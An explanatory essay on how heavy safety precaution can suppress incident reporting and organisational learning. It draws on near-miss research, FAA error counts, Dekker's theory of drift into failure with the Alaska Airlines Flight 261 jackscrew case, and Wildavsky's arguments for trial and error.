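# Can heavy precaution undermine the feedback that safety depends on?

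## How organisations learn from small failures

Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and banks work under heavy precaution, meaning many layers of rules, approvals, audits, targets or penalties that aim to prevent failure. They also depend on information about the failures that still happen. A nurse who reports a wrong label on a syringe gives the hospital a chance to fix the labelling before it kills someone. Safety researchers disagree about whether heavy precaution can keep an organisation from hearing about problems without making those problems any rarer. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine, heavy industry and finance, but the question now arises in the oversight of AI models too.

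Here, an incident is an unwanted event in operation, with or without harm, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies in borderline cases. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, treat a near miss as an accident sequence that stopped just before the end, with one or two elements missing. They also want workers to report dangerous conditions, such as a badly corroded safety valve, even when nothing has happened yet.

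### Why small failures matter

Disasters are too rare and too damaging for organisations to rely on them for lessons. A refinery can run for decades without an explosion, but small incidents are far more common. In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the serious accidents at the tip, and the idea took hold that preventing the less serious accidents would also reduce the number of serious ones.

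Reporting systems rest on a similar pair of premises. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, many near misses usually come before a major harmful event and share its causes. If both premises hold, an organisation can study the causes of disasters without waiting for one to happen. It can also do so cheaply. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a book chapter on the strengths and weaknesses of these systems, quotes an older estimate that the main US aviation reporting scheme spent about $3 million a year on some 30,000 reports, or $100 each.

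The premises are less secure than the triangle makes them look. The same chapter describes Wright's analysis of confidential reports from Scottish railway staff, which separated near misses (such as a train overshooting a platform) from unsafe acts (such as a driver carrying out a brake test in a way that defeats its purpose). Technical faults made up about 21% of the causal factors in the near misses and 1% in the unsafe acts, while organisational and managerial factors made up 30% and 54%. A railway that collected only one sort of report would therefore get a different picture of its problems depending on which sort it collected. Whether counts of small incidents predict deaths is a separate question, which other studies have tested.

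Heinrich's ratios can also depend on who reports. Between 1997 and 2000, US railways recorded 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among their own workers on duty, and 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. That is about 284 injuries per death for employees and 47 for contractors. The chapter suggests that contractors may do deadlier work or may be more reluctant to report injuries, but which explanation is right can't be determined from these figures.

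### The path of one event

Gnoni and Saleh give the example of a crane operator on a construction site who drops a heavy load when, by luck, nobody is standing underneath. For this near miss to help prevent a later death, the organisation has to take it through a series of stages. Phimister and colleagues identified seven in *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), drawing on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites.

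Someone must first recognise the dropped load as a safety matter and then report it, and neither step is automatic. Gnoni and Saleh recount that 68% of respondents in research by Phimister and colleagues were confused about what counted as a near miss. Loose scaffolding that has not yet fallen is harder to classify than a falling load. Next, someone has to pick out the report as worth a closer look. In the US nuclear industry, for example, two engineers screen each report from a power plant against fixed criteria.

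Causal analysis comes next, and Gnoni and Saleh want it to run in both directions. Looking backwards, the analyst keeps asking why the load fell until the answers cover equipment, training and management. Looking forwards, the analyst asks what else would have had to be true for the load to kill somebody, and whether a safeguard or chance prevented it. The site then chooses a remedy, such as better grips, a lower weight limit or a rule that no one walks under a moving load. The last two stages are telling the people who need to know and checking that the remedy is in place and works. According to an OSHwiki article on near misses in the oil and gas industry, the correction removes the particular hazard, and the organisation may also learn something that prevents similar incidents elsewhere.

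Learning can break down at any stage, even after someone has reported the event. Repeated warning events preceded the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and investigators found that existing processes had not revealed how dangerous those events were. People can also draw the wrong lesson. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a conference paper on process safety, cites research in which people took a near miss for a modest success, concluded that they had overestimated the risk, and behaved more riskily afterwards. For example, a foreman on a building site might decide that walking under the crane is fine because a load fell and nobody got hurt.

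### What the record measures

Managers and regulators rarely see incidents themselves. They see a record of them, and the size of that record follows a simple identity:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

The chance of being reported is the chance that an incident somebody has noticed reaches the official count. If a worker reports an event but a manager files it under another heading, it counts as unreported here. Multiplying this chance by the chance of being noticed gives the capture rate, which is the share of actual events that the organisation's own systems record.

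Suppose a plant has 1,000 true incidents a year. Staff notice half of them and report 60% of those they notice, so the record contains 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 300. Management brings in a new control, with stricter procedures and penalties for breaking them, which reduces true incidents to 800. But because staff now worry about the penalties, they report only 30% of the incidents they notice, and the record contains 800 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 120.

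| | True incidents | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Recorded | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 300 | 700 |
| Control that discourages reporting | 800 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 120 | 680 |
| Control that encourages reporting | 800 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 360 | 440 |

Recorded incidents have fallen by 60%, but actual incidents have fallen by only 20%. A manager who assumed that the capture rate was still 0.3 would infer 400 incidents when there were really 800. The plant is safer than it was, but it has far fewer cases to learn from, and the number of unrecorded incidents has hardly changed.

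In the table's last row, the control again cuts incidents by 20%, but this time it increases the share that people report, so recorded incidents rise by 20%. Anyone judging the plant by its record would conclude that the control had failed.

These chances are invented, but a reporting rate near 0.6 is plausible. *A Comprehensive Method for the Assessment of Industrial Injury Events* summarises Weddle's survey of 372 hospital cleaning and support workers. Of the 108 who had been injured in the previous year, 38.9% had not reported it. Their most common reason was that the injury was minor, though many of the injuries had required medical care or time off work.

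Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 29 to 83% fewer deaths and 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, the two measures she considers hardest to under-report. Yet they recorded more injuries in total. The most likely explanation is that union mines report a larger share of their injuries. She controlled for many differences between the mines, but others may play a part because the study did not follow the same mines before and after a change.

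Earlier studies, based mostly on injury counts from the 1970s, tended to find that union mines were no safer than non-union mines, or were more dangerous. Appleton and Baker (1984) looked for reasons, such as lower motivation among union miners, but the difference may have come at least partly from how mines reported injuries.

### Telling fewer incidents from fewer reports

A count of reports is a single number, so it can't determine the three unknowns in the identity, however carefully the reports are handled. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* describes a drive that raised junior doctors' reports from 15 a month to 29. That rise doesn't show that the hospital became twice as dangerous. Across England, hospital staff filed 66,931 incident reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in 2013 alone, as the national system spread.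 *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found essentially no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate adjusted for patients' risk, and advised against judging hospitals by their reports, as regulators were doing at the time.

Independent measurement can separate the unknowns because it counts events without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. It takes three main forms.

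Three sources of data on harm depend less on people choosing to report it. In record review, trained reviewers read a sample of files, such as patients' notes, and count the harm they find, whether or not anyone reported it, but they miss harm that nobody wrote down. Some data is collected automatically. Airlines check flight recorders for moments when an aircraft left its normal limits, and radar software can flag two aircraft that come too close. The third source is deaths, which are very hard to leave out of a record but are few, so the numbers vary a lot by chance. The range around Morantz's estimate for deaths spans 54 percentage points, compared with 18 for traumatic injuries.

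Surveys such as Weddle's sit somewhere in between. They still rely on people's candour, but towards a researcher and not an employer.

American air traffic control shows how an independent count can help explain a rise in reported errors. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and when a controller's actions cause a breach, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls it an operational error. Recorded errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA reasonably credited better reporting, including a new scheme that let controllers report without punishment, but part of the increase was real. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), looked at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where software had detected errors automatically for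 years. A new willingness to report should have made little difference there, yet errors rose by 39%, from 353 to 489.

Another part of the increase came from reclassification rather than from more errors or more candour. After a safety office withdrew a waiver that had let aircraft land closer together in Southern California, the FAA reclassified 147 landings as errors, which made up 23% of the total rise of 653. The high-altitude centres accounted for another 136. The auditors offer several causes for the remaining 370 but don't give an exact split.

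Automatic detection still depends on people to review its output. At the airport facilities, FAA staff investigated only alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The agency had also moved investigations from at least 300 people, many perhaps part-time, to 16.

### Four ways a control can weaken feedback

Fear of punishment is the most familiar reason people don't report small failures. Howell and colleagues found lower reporting rates at English hospitals where more staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents, and higher rates where more staff said that it encouraged reporting. Both correlations were weak (−0.18 and 0.26), and they cannot establish whether staff perceptions influenced reporting or the reverse. People also keep quiet for other reasons, such as loyalty to colleagues and worry about looking stupid.

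Targets for the number of incidents affect managers more than front-line staff. A manager judged on that number can lower it by preventing incidents or by reclassifying them, and reclassifying is quicker. The Inspector General found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach control facility had deliberately filed controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events" to bring the number down. This hid the errors however willing controllers were to report them. The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager and promised to speed up automatic detection there, according to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008).

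Too many reports can overwhelm the people who review them. Tony Gower-Jones of the Tripod Foundation told New Energy World that an organisation of 3,000 people may log 2,000 to 10,000 near misses a year, most of them of little value on their own. At the upper figure, each member of a five-person safety team would have to review about nine reports every working day. A rule that makes staff report more can therefore raise the share of near misses that get reported and still leave the organisation knowing less, because important reports go unread.

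Finally, an organisation can lose feedback because it has too few events to learn from, even when the control works and nobody hides anything. If true incidents fall from 1,000 to 10 and the capture rate stays at 0.3, the record holds three cases, too few to show a pattern. Staff may also lose their sense of what danger looks like. Van der Schaaf, an early researcher on near misses, said one aim of a reporting system was to keep people alert when accident rates are low.

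### Where the disagreement lies

Writers on safety weigh these effects differently, and four positions recur. Some, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, hold that compliance hides risk, because an organisation can follow its rules and keep a clean record while it drifts towards an accident. Others hold that safety needs variation and small failures, because people learn to handle trouble by meeting it in small doses and adjusting. Defenders of control reply that rules, checks and enforcement prevent deaths, and that any loss of reports is a smaller problem than the harm these measures avert. A fourth group holds that whether strict rules suppress reports depends on how an organisation treats the people who make them, so staff can speak up in one organisation and stay silent in another under the same rules.

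## The case that compliance hides risk: drift into failure

Dekker argues in *Why we need new accident models* that an organisation in a very safe industry may move towards a major accident through small steps that each look normal and acceptable, often with its regulator's approval. He calls this drift into failure. Investigators usually look for a part that broke or a person who broke a rule, and he argues that they can find both and still miss the drift that explains the accident.

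### How drift works

Every safety-critical business has to stay safe and solvent, but it gets much better information about its finances than about its safety. An airline that greases a part less often knows almost at once how many hours of work it has saved. It has no comparable measure of the safety it has lost, because the part keeps working. After months without trouble, managers conclude that the change was harmless, although luck or some unrelated safeguard may have protected them. Competition and tight budgets then push them to look for the next saving.

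A company that judges each new saving against current practice rather than the original standard can end up with practices it would never have approved at the start. Few engineers would approve quadrupling a maintenance interval, but increasing it by a third five times in a row more than quadruples it.

Regulators, manufacturers and safety committees are there to stop this, but Dekker thinks they can drift along with the operator, because they work from the same incomplete information and face pressures of their own. A committee that hears of no failures has little reason to refuse a longer interval, and once it approves one, what used to be an exception becomes the rule.

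Drift can therefore cut off feedback without anyone hiding anything. If an airline has to check a part every 2,500 hours, a check at 5,000 hours is an incident that somebody might report. Once the airline makes 5,000 hours the standard, the same check is routine, and no one notices it as an incident. Dekker concludes that a just culture, meaning a rule that honest mistakes reported in good faith go unpunished, would not help, because even mechanics who feel safe reporting won't report what they regard as a normal night's work. He also doubts that incident reports can do much more for safety in industries as safe as Western commercial aviation, where he thinks accidents grow out of normal work rather than earlier incidents.

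### Where the idea comes from

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in 1978 that disasters have an incubation period, during which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up without anyone acting on them. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, adopt his idea that ordinary administration can let a risk grow. Without any bad intentions, officials hold mistaken assumptions, dismiss complaints from outsiders and are reluctant to imagine the worst.

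Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why the movement tends to go in one direction. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises his model, in which work takes place within three boundaries. The company goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload becomes more than people will accept if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the economic boundary by asking for lower costs, while workers move it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes tend to move work towards the accident boundary. Nothing pushes back with the same force because people often can't see that boundary until they cross it, so Rasmussen proposed marking it more clearly.

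The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, engineers and managers found it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Dekker emphasises her point that harm can follow even when everybody obeys the rules.

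Scott Snook, by contrast, described a practical drift away from written procedure in his study of the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Units found that they could not do their jobs while following every rule, so each worked out its own shortcuts, and the people who wrote the rules never heard about them. In Dekker's account, the rules can drift too, so an auditor who compares practice with the rules may find nothing wrong.

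### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A long screw, called the jackscrew, set the angle of the aircraft's tailplane by turning inside a nut. The nut's metal is softer than the screw's, so its threads wear first, and they wear much faster without grease. During the flight the threads failed completely, the tailplane swung far outside its normal range, and the pilots could not regain control.

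Airlines took two main precautions against this. Mechanics greased the jackscrew at set intervals and, less often, measured the looseness between screw and nut, known as end play, to find out how far the threads had worn.

The table shows how Alaska's greasing interval changed. The 1985 figure comes from Dekker, and the figures from 1987 onwards come from *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent to the FAA after investigating the crash.

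| Year | Alaska's greasing interval (flight hours) | Change | Manufacturer's guidance to airlines (flight hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | | 600–900 |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% | 600–900 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | 600–900 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | 600–900 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | 600–900 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | +59% | 3,600 |

For most of this period, the interval between greasings of the jackscrew grew without anyone at Alaska having to decide that it needed less grease. In 1988 the airline attached the job to every eighth A check, a package of routine maintenance done every 125 flight hours, so mechanics greased the jackscrew every 1,000 hours. When the airline extended the time between A checks to 150 hours and then 200, the greasing interval rose to 1,200 and then 1,600 hours. In 1996 Alaska gave the job its own task card with a limit of eight months and no limit in flight hours,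 which came to about 2,550 hours at the rate its aircraft were flying.

The interval between end play checks grew in the same way, from 5,000 flight hours to about 9,550 between 1985 and 1996. Alaska did the check at every other C check, a larger inspection. To justify the last extension, the airline gave the FAA an analysis of the maintenance histories of five aircraft. Because of those histories, it put two other lubrication jobs on shorter intervals, but it did not consider the end play check separately. The NTSB was concerned that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the absence of any significant maintenance history for the jackscrew as reason enough to check it less often. This is the uneven feedback that Dekker describes, in which people take a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety.

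Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft's end play in September 1997. They measured 0.040 inch, exactly the permitted limit, and the day shift planned to replace the nut. A later shift measured 0.033 inch, and the aircraft went back into service with the old nut. That decision was more defensible than it looks now, because the expected wear rate was only about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, even a nut at the limit would have reached about 0.049 inch by the time of the crash, nearly 9,000 hours later, and the NTSB estimated that the threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inch. But this nut wore several times faster than expected, and its next check was not due until March 2000.

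Greasing had also gone wrong. According to Alaska's records, a mechanic greased the jackscrew in September 1999. Boeing, which by then owned the manufacturer, estimated that the job took about four and a half person-hours, but the mechanic said it took him about one. He often worked outdoors at night with a lamp on his head, reaching through access panels barely large enough for a hand. Dekker notes that the recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate greasing at that interval, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of the accident, adds that dry residue had plugged the passage through which grease reaches the threads. Compliance hid the risk because the airline had a record of a completed job while the part was running dry.

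The investigators' figures differ from Dekker's in places. He measures the increase in the greasing interval from about 300 hours, which the manufacturer, Douglas, specified when it certified the MD-80's predecessor in the 1960s. The NTSB found that the planning documents Douglas first gave airlines instead listed 600 to 900 hours. By that standard, Alaska's final interval was three to four times the recommended length, rather than seven or eight. Dekker also puts the interval at 1,000 hours in 1987, but Alaska was greasing every 500 hours that year, more often than in 1985, and then doubled the interval in a single year.

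An even larger jump came from the bodies meant to protect the aircraft. In 1996 an industry process raised the manufacturer's recommended interval from 600–900 hours to 3,600 in one revision. The people involved did not consider the earlier figure or consult Boeing's design engineers, who did not know about the change. An FAA inspector then accepted Alaska's move to eight months after the airline showed him the new recommendation. The protective bodies moved along with the operator, as Dekker claims, but not in small steps.

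Dekker is also too generous when he writes that nobody violated any rules. Alaska's end play interval of 9,550 hours fell within the manufacturer's 30-month limit but far exceeded its recommended 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours. Dekker himself reports that the airline measured end play with a single homemade tool that fell far short of the manufacturer's specifications.

### When safety work adds to the risk

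An organisation could drift under light precaution as well as heavy, so drift alone doesn't show that rules and audits are harmful. Dekker and Pitzer argue that they are. They note that injury rates have levelled off in many industries, and that companies with excellent injury records, such as BP before the disasters at Texas City and Macondo, have still had large fatal accidents. After reviewing the safety literature, they suggest that safety bureaucracy contributes to both problems in four ways.

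Managers who have gone years without a recorded injury may come to feel invulnerable. They may take that record as proof that they have the company's risks under control, and then find a warning hard to believe.

Bureaucracy also diverts effort. If managers assume that every incident is preventable, they investigate every incident, and staff collect more data than anyone analyses. Dekker and Pitzer cite work by Hallowell and Gambatese on construction, which ranked written safety policies, record-keeping, incident investigation and emergency planning as low-yield measures, and ranked senior management support and worker involvement much higher. Dekker (2014), in *Employees A Problem to Control or Solution to Harness?*, concludes that the low-ranked measures make no real difference to safety. The ranking can't establish this, because it came from a Delphi study, which pools expert opinion.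 Dekker's conclusion also fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because record-keeping and incident investigation are two ways a company learns about problems.

Old practices persist because rules are easier to add than to remove. Dekker quotes the safety researcher René Amalberti, who complained that aviation adds more than 200 policies and rules a year and never removes old ones, since nobody really knows which of them keep aircraft safe. Some rules can also be dangerous in conditions their writers did not foresee. In the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, for example, some people survived by breaking the rules while others obeyed them and died.

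In the remaining mechanism, people whose bonuses, contracts and promotions depend on low injury numbers suppress bad news. Dekker and Pitzer rely here on the US Government Accountability Office, which heard from experts that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting but found little research on the question.

In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues, including Dekker, named part of this problem "safety clutter". They meant procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that contribute nothing to the safety of the actual work. They traced it to measures that were duplicated, applied too widely or specified in too much detail. A case Dekker described in 2014 fits the second cause. An Australian wildlife surveyor had to wear a hard hat even in treeless fields, where it had nothing to protect against. The surveyor also had to wear long sleeves,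 long trousers, safety glasses and steel-capped boots, and Dekker points out that so much clothing could bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate.

Clutter of this kind wastes time and goodwill, but Dekker and Pitzer offer little direct evidence that it leads to disasters such as refinery explosions, and they present their conclusion as a possibility. They chose which parts of the literature to review because earlier research already pointed to effects like these. Their list of companies that had good numbers and then a disaster leaves out companies that had good numbers and no disaster, so it can't establish that good numbers make a disaster more likely. Injury rates may also have levelled off simply because companies made the easy improvements first.

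Dekker and Pitzer do not want to abolish safety rules. They accept that surgical checklists have improved patient safety, and attribute this partly to the relative calm before an operation. They also say that the value of any practice depends on how safe the industry already is. Dekker writes that regulation and standardisation greatly improved safety in the twentieth century. He thinks the gains are now shrinking in many industries, and he wants a balance between written procedure and workers' expertise.

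### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

Dekker holds that all organisations are continually adrift within their safety limits, which makes his theory hard to test. An analyst can call a series of small adaptations drift if it ends in a crash, but the same adaptations look like efficiency or good judgement if it doesn't. An analyst who works backwards from a crash picks out the one adaptation that proved fatal and ignores the others that did no harm.

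Dekker and Pitzer themselves warn against this kind of hindsight, and criticise the sociologist Andrew Hopkins for saying that managers visiting the Macondo rig had missed a chance to prevent the disaster a few hours later. Their warning also applies to any account of drift that works backwards from an accident. According to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, Dekker believes that the safety boundary in a complex system keeps moving and is essentially unknowable until the crash. If that were true, nobody could use his theory to warn of an accident in time to prevent it.

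He and Pitzer nevertheless suggest that managers look for warning signs by asking whether people still discuss risk when everything looks safe, how far real work differs from the work managers imagine, and whether anybody has the authority and resources to challenge the accepted view of a danger. These questions are sensible but have no thresholds, so a manager can't tell how large a gap is too large, and an outsider can't check afterwards whether a warning was right.

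Alaska's greasing intervals were much easier to judge, because there were other figures to compare them with. From 1988 until the guidance changed in 1996, they exceeded the top of the manufacturer's range. The manufacturer, by then called McDonnell Douglas, surveyed airlines and sent them a letter with the results in 1991. The 11 MD-80 operators that replied were greasing the jackscrew every 804 hours on average, and McDonnell Douglas repeated its advice to grease it every 600. Alaska's maintenance department received the letter that year, when the airline had just moved to 1,200 hours. The survey also asked for wear rates based on end play checks, so Dekker is wrong to say that the manufacturer had shown no interest in those measurements.

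Other airlines faced the same competition without drifting as far. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reports that some were still greasing the jackscrew every 500 hours at the time of the crash. Alaska was the only US carrier that had set calendar limits for greasing and for end play checks with no limit on flight hours, even though the nut wears with use, not time. When the FAA ordered every MD-80 operator to inspect its jackscrews after the crash, two more aircraft had severely worn nuts, and AVM Magazine reports that both belonged to Alaska.

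An inspector who compared Alaska's intervals with the original guidance, or with its competitors' intervals, could therefore have found the drift years before the accident. Comparing each interval with the previous one would have raised much less concern. The NTSB later asked the FAA to make the first kind of comparison across the industry. The FAA was to find every maintenance interval for a critical component that someone had lengthened without engineering data, and to judge intervals on newer aircraft models against those on the models they derived from. Such a search would probably flag many longer intervals that are harmless, so an airline could use it to decide where to look but not to predict when a crash would happen. It would also detect drift only in recorded numbers, so it would miss a mechanic who gradually spends less time on each greasing.

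### Erosion as an argument for enforcement

Dekker, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, describes drift as a gradual erosion of safety constraints or their enforcement. By that description, flight 261 is an odd example of the harm done by heavy precaution. The jackscrew was subject to plenty of committees and approvals, but mechanics greased and measured it less and less often. By the time it failed, it had too little precaution, partly because of the layers of oversight above it.

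The NTSB responded by asking for tighter control. It wanted an inspector to sign off on each greasing and airlines to submit technical data before lengthening any maintenance interval that could affect a critical component. It also found that the FAA's surveillance of Alaska Airlines had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

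Before the crash, mechanics did not have to record end play readings within the limits, so nobody could follow the wear on a particular aircraft from one check to the next. The board also recommended that airlines keep every reading permanently, calculate wear rates for each aircraft and report them to the FAA. This would add paperwork, but it would also give airlines and the FAA feedback on wear that they had never had.

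Dekker objects that the board spent 250 pages proving that maintenance and inspection did not work, then fell back on them as the last resort. But he quotes only half of the board's conclusion. The board recommended that designers remove the danger where practicable, and rely on a thorough maintenance and inspection process only where no practicable design alternative existed. It also asked the FAA to require a fail-safe mechanism for the jackscrew if that proved practicable. Its reasoning was close to Dekker's, since it noted that people sometimes skip or botch even simple maintenance tasks.

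The greasing interval is a better argument against relying on enforcement. By 1996 the manufacturer's guidance allowed 3,600 flight hours between greasings, so an inspector who enforced it strictly would have found Alaska well within the limit. But enforcing the interval for the end play check might have saved the aircraft. If the FAA had held Alaska to the manufacturer's recommended limit in flight hours, mechanics would have had to measure the nut again at least 1,800 hours before the crash and could have found the wear in time.

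## The case that safety needs variation and small failures

Mechanics could measure wear in the jackscrew because engineers already knew how its nut would fail. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more interested in dangers that nobody yet knows to look for. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people find out what is safe by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, so a society that forbids mistakes also stops learning what is dangerous. The safety researchers René Amalberti and Erik Hollnagel have made related arguments, Amalberti about industries that already have few accidents and Hollnagel about everyday work. All three accept some precautions but think an organisation can make itself less safe by trying to eliminate every failure.

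### Learning by trial and error

Wildavsky objected to a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a technology without first proving it harmless. He attacked it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Proving that something will never cause harm is extremely expensive, because there is always another possible harm to rule out. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would forbid everything new, and Wildavsky was certain the steam engine would have failed the test.

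Early versions of a machine are rarely reliable. Engineers fix the faults as they come to light, so later buyers benefit from mistakes that earlier buyers had to put up with. Fewer trials expose fewer faults, so more of them remain. Banning a new technology also leaves people exposed to the dangers of the older one it would have replaced.

The same activity can also create both safety and danger. Wildavsky opens *Searching for Safety* with the example of jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during a run but lowers it over the rest of the day. A doctor who considered only the risk during the run would advise against jogging.

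### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harm, from resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. Risk managers already knew the distinction under other names, according to a review published by the Cato Institute, but Wildavsky used it to argue that governments relied too heavily on anticipation.

According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires knowing what the harm would be, how likely it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience takes less foresight but more resources, such as money, skills and communications, that people can apply to whatever problem comes up. For example, a hospital with spare beds and experienced nurses can cope with an epidemic that nobody predicted, while one that spent the same money on preventing a particular infection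 may not be able to.

This is why Wildavsky saw wealth as a form of protection. He and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace would. The estimate assumes that income itself protects health, but healthier men may also earn more.

Wildavsky argued for balancing anticipation with resilience, since relying on resilience alone would overwhelm people's capacity to respond. For energy policy, he suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping a variety of energy sources, so that people could respond if one failed. He defended nuclear power on these grounds, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

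He also argued that guarding against every conceivable harm would make serious accidents rarer but worse. Small firms can't afford all the precautions, so production moves to a few large organisations that tend to respond to trouble slowly and in the same way. When something unexpected happens, it affects more people, and the money that could have paid for a response has already been spent on prevention. He offered no data in the letter. The argument depends on precautions costing small firms proportionately more, which is plausible for licensing and testing but not for every safety rule.

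### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error works well when mistakes are small, easy to notice and possible to repair, but badly when a single mistake could be final. Suppose that each trial of a technology carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecoverable disaster. The chance of getting through 1,000 trials is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and after a disaster there may be nobody left to use the lesson. Wildavsky compared trial without error to a film gangster's threat that your first mistake will be your last, and for a few technologies that might be true.

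Wildavsky partly accepted this objection. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from if it saw its surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. In his later book, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

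Another reply is that precautions can also harm people. In 2003 San Francisco adopted a version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty was not a reason to postpone protective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that this assumes the measures do no harm, and that the city should compare the harm the measures prevent with the harm they cause.

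That comparison makes sense when the harms are similar, such as deaths from a new drug and deaths from delaying it. It is much less reassuring when one of the harms is irreversible, and it doesn't settle which harms are irreversible. Wildavsky wrote that people can anticipate risk only from experience or theory, and that if experience is unsafe, only theory is left. People therefore have to rely on the kind of prediction he distrusted when his exception for unrecoverable harm applies.

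### Safety devices that interfere with one another

Even where prevention is the right aim, more precautions may not achieve it. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 article based on a chapter of the book, Nichols and Wildavsky criticised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for strengthening reactors one part at a time. They drew on conversations with NRC staff, several of whom shared their worry.

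One example is the snubber, which anchors a pipe to the reactor building to protect the pipe in an earthquake. "Four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers," an inspector said, and at some plants the list of snubbers took up about a third of the technical specifications. Each one can fail, and workers have to remove it for inspection and may put it back out of line. Snubbers also make the piping more rigid, which puts it under more stress when it heats up or cools down by hundreds of degrees. This happens whenever a reactor starts or stops, which is far more often than earthquakes happen.

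Some precautions also make it harder to find faults. Insulation protects workers from hot pipes but can hide cracks and corrosion. At a plant in Vermont, NRC staff wanted the owner to fill the containment building with an inert gas to keep hydrogen from burning during an accident. The owner objected that workers would need breathing apparatus to go inside, where it was hot and cramped and their air lines could snag. It argued that they would therefore inspect the equipment less, which could make a serious accident more likely.

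Detailed rules can also give inspectors more work than they can do. An NRC section chief who had covered two construction sites with 7,500 workers said he could not possibly have looked at 1% of what they did. NRC representatives told Congress they completed only about 30% of required inspections. An NRC engineer said that when inspectors found a dangerous combination of faults, they had to write it up as a series of minor deviations, so the plant's owner concluded they were just picking on him.

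The Tennessee Valley Authority proposed another way to control hydrogen at its Sequoyah plant. Igniters would burn off the gas as it formed, so that small burns would prevent a large explosion. This is close to a literal case of small failures preventing a big one, but the igniters were also an extra safety device.

Nichols and Wildavsky therefore show that precautions can interfere with one another, but not that plants with more precautions are less safe overall. They admit that nobody knows how safe the plants are under the NRC's approach, and that adding devices is not always unsafe. They recommend fewer detailed specifications and more general performance standards, so that regulators can judge the plant as a whole.

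Their most dramatic example, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, gives their case little support. They partly blame the disaster on testing, because the operators were trying to find out how long a slowing turbine could power the plant during a blackout. But the operators first had to disable several automatic shutdown and emergency cooling systems, so Chernobyl is at least as good an argument for leaving precautions in place.

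### When accidents become too rare to learn from

Success creates a different problem. Amalberti argued in 2001 that once a transport system has only about one disaster per ten million events, it runs short of information on how to get any safer. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would expect one disaster about every 27 years and would have a 69% chance of getting through a given decade without one. If its risk doubled, that chance would still be 48%, so its managers could not tell from the accident record whether the airline was getting safer or more dangerous.

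The few accidents that do happen may not help much either. Elvik, who examined Amalberti's argument using Norway's railways, explains that accidents in a very safe system have little in common, so each offers limited lessons for preventing the next. Managers then turn to other indicators, such as incident reports. These help only if the incidents resemble future accidents, which Amalberti doubted.

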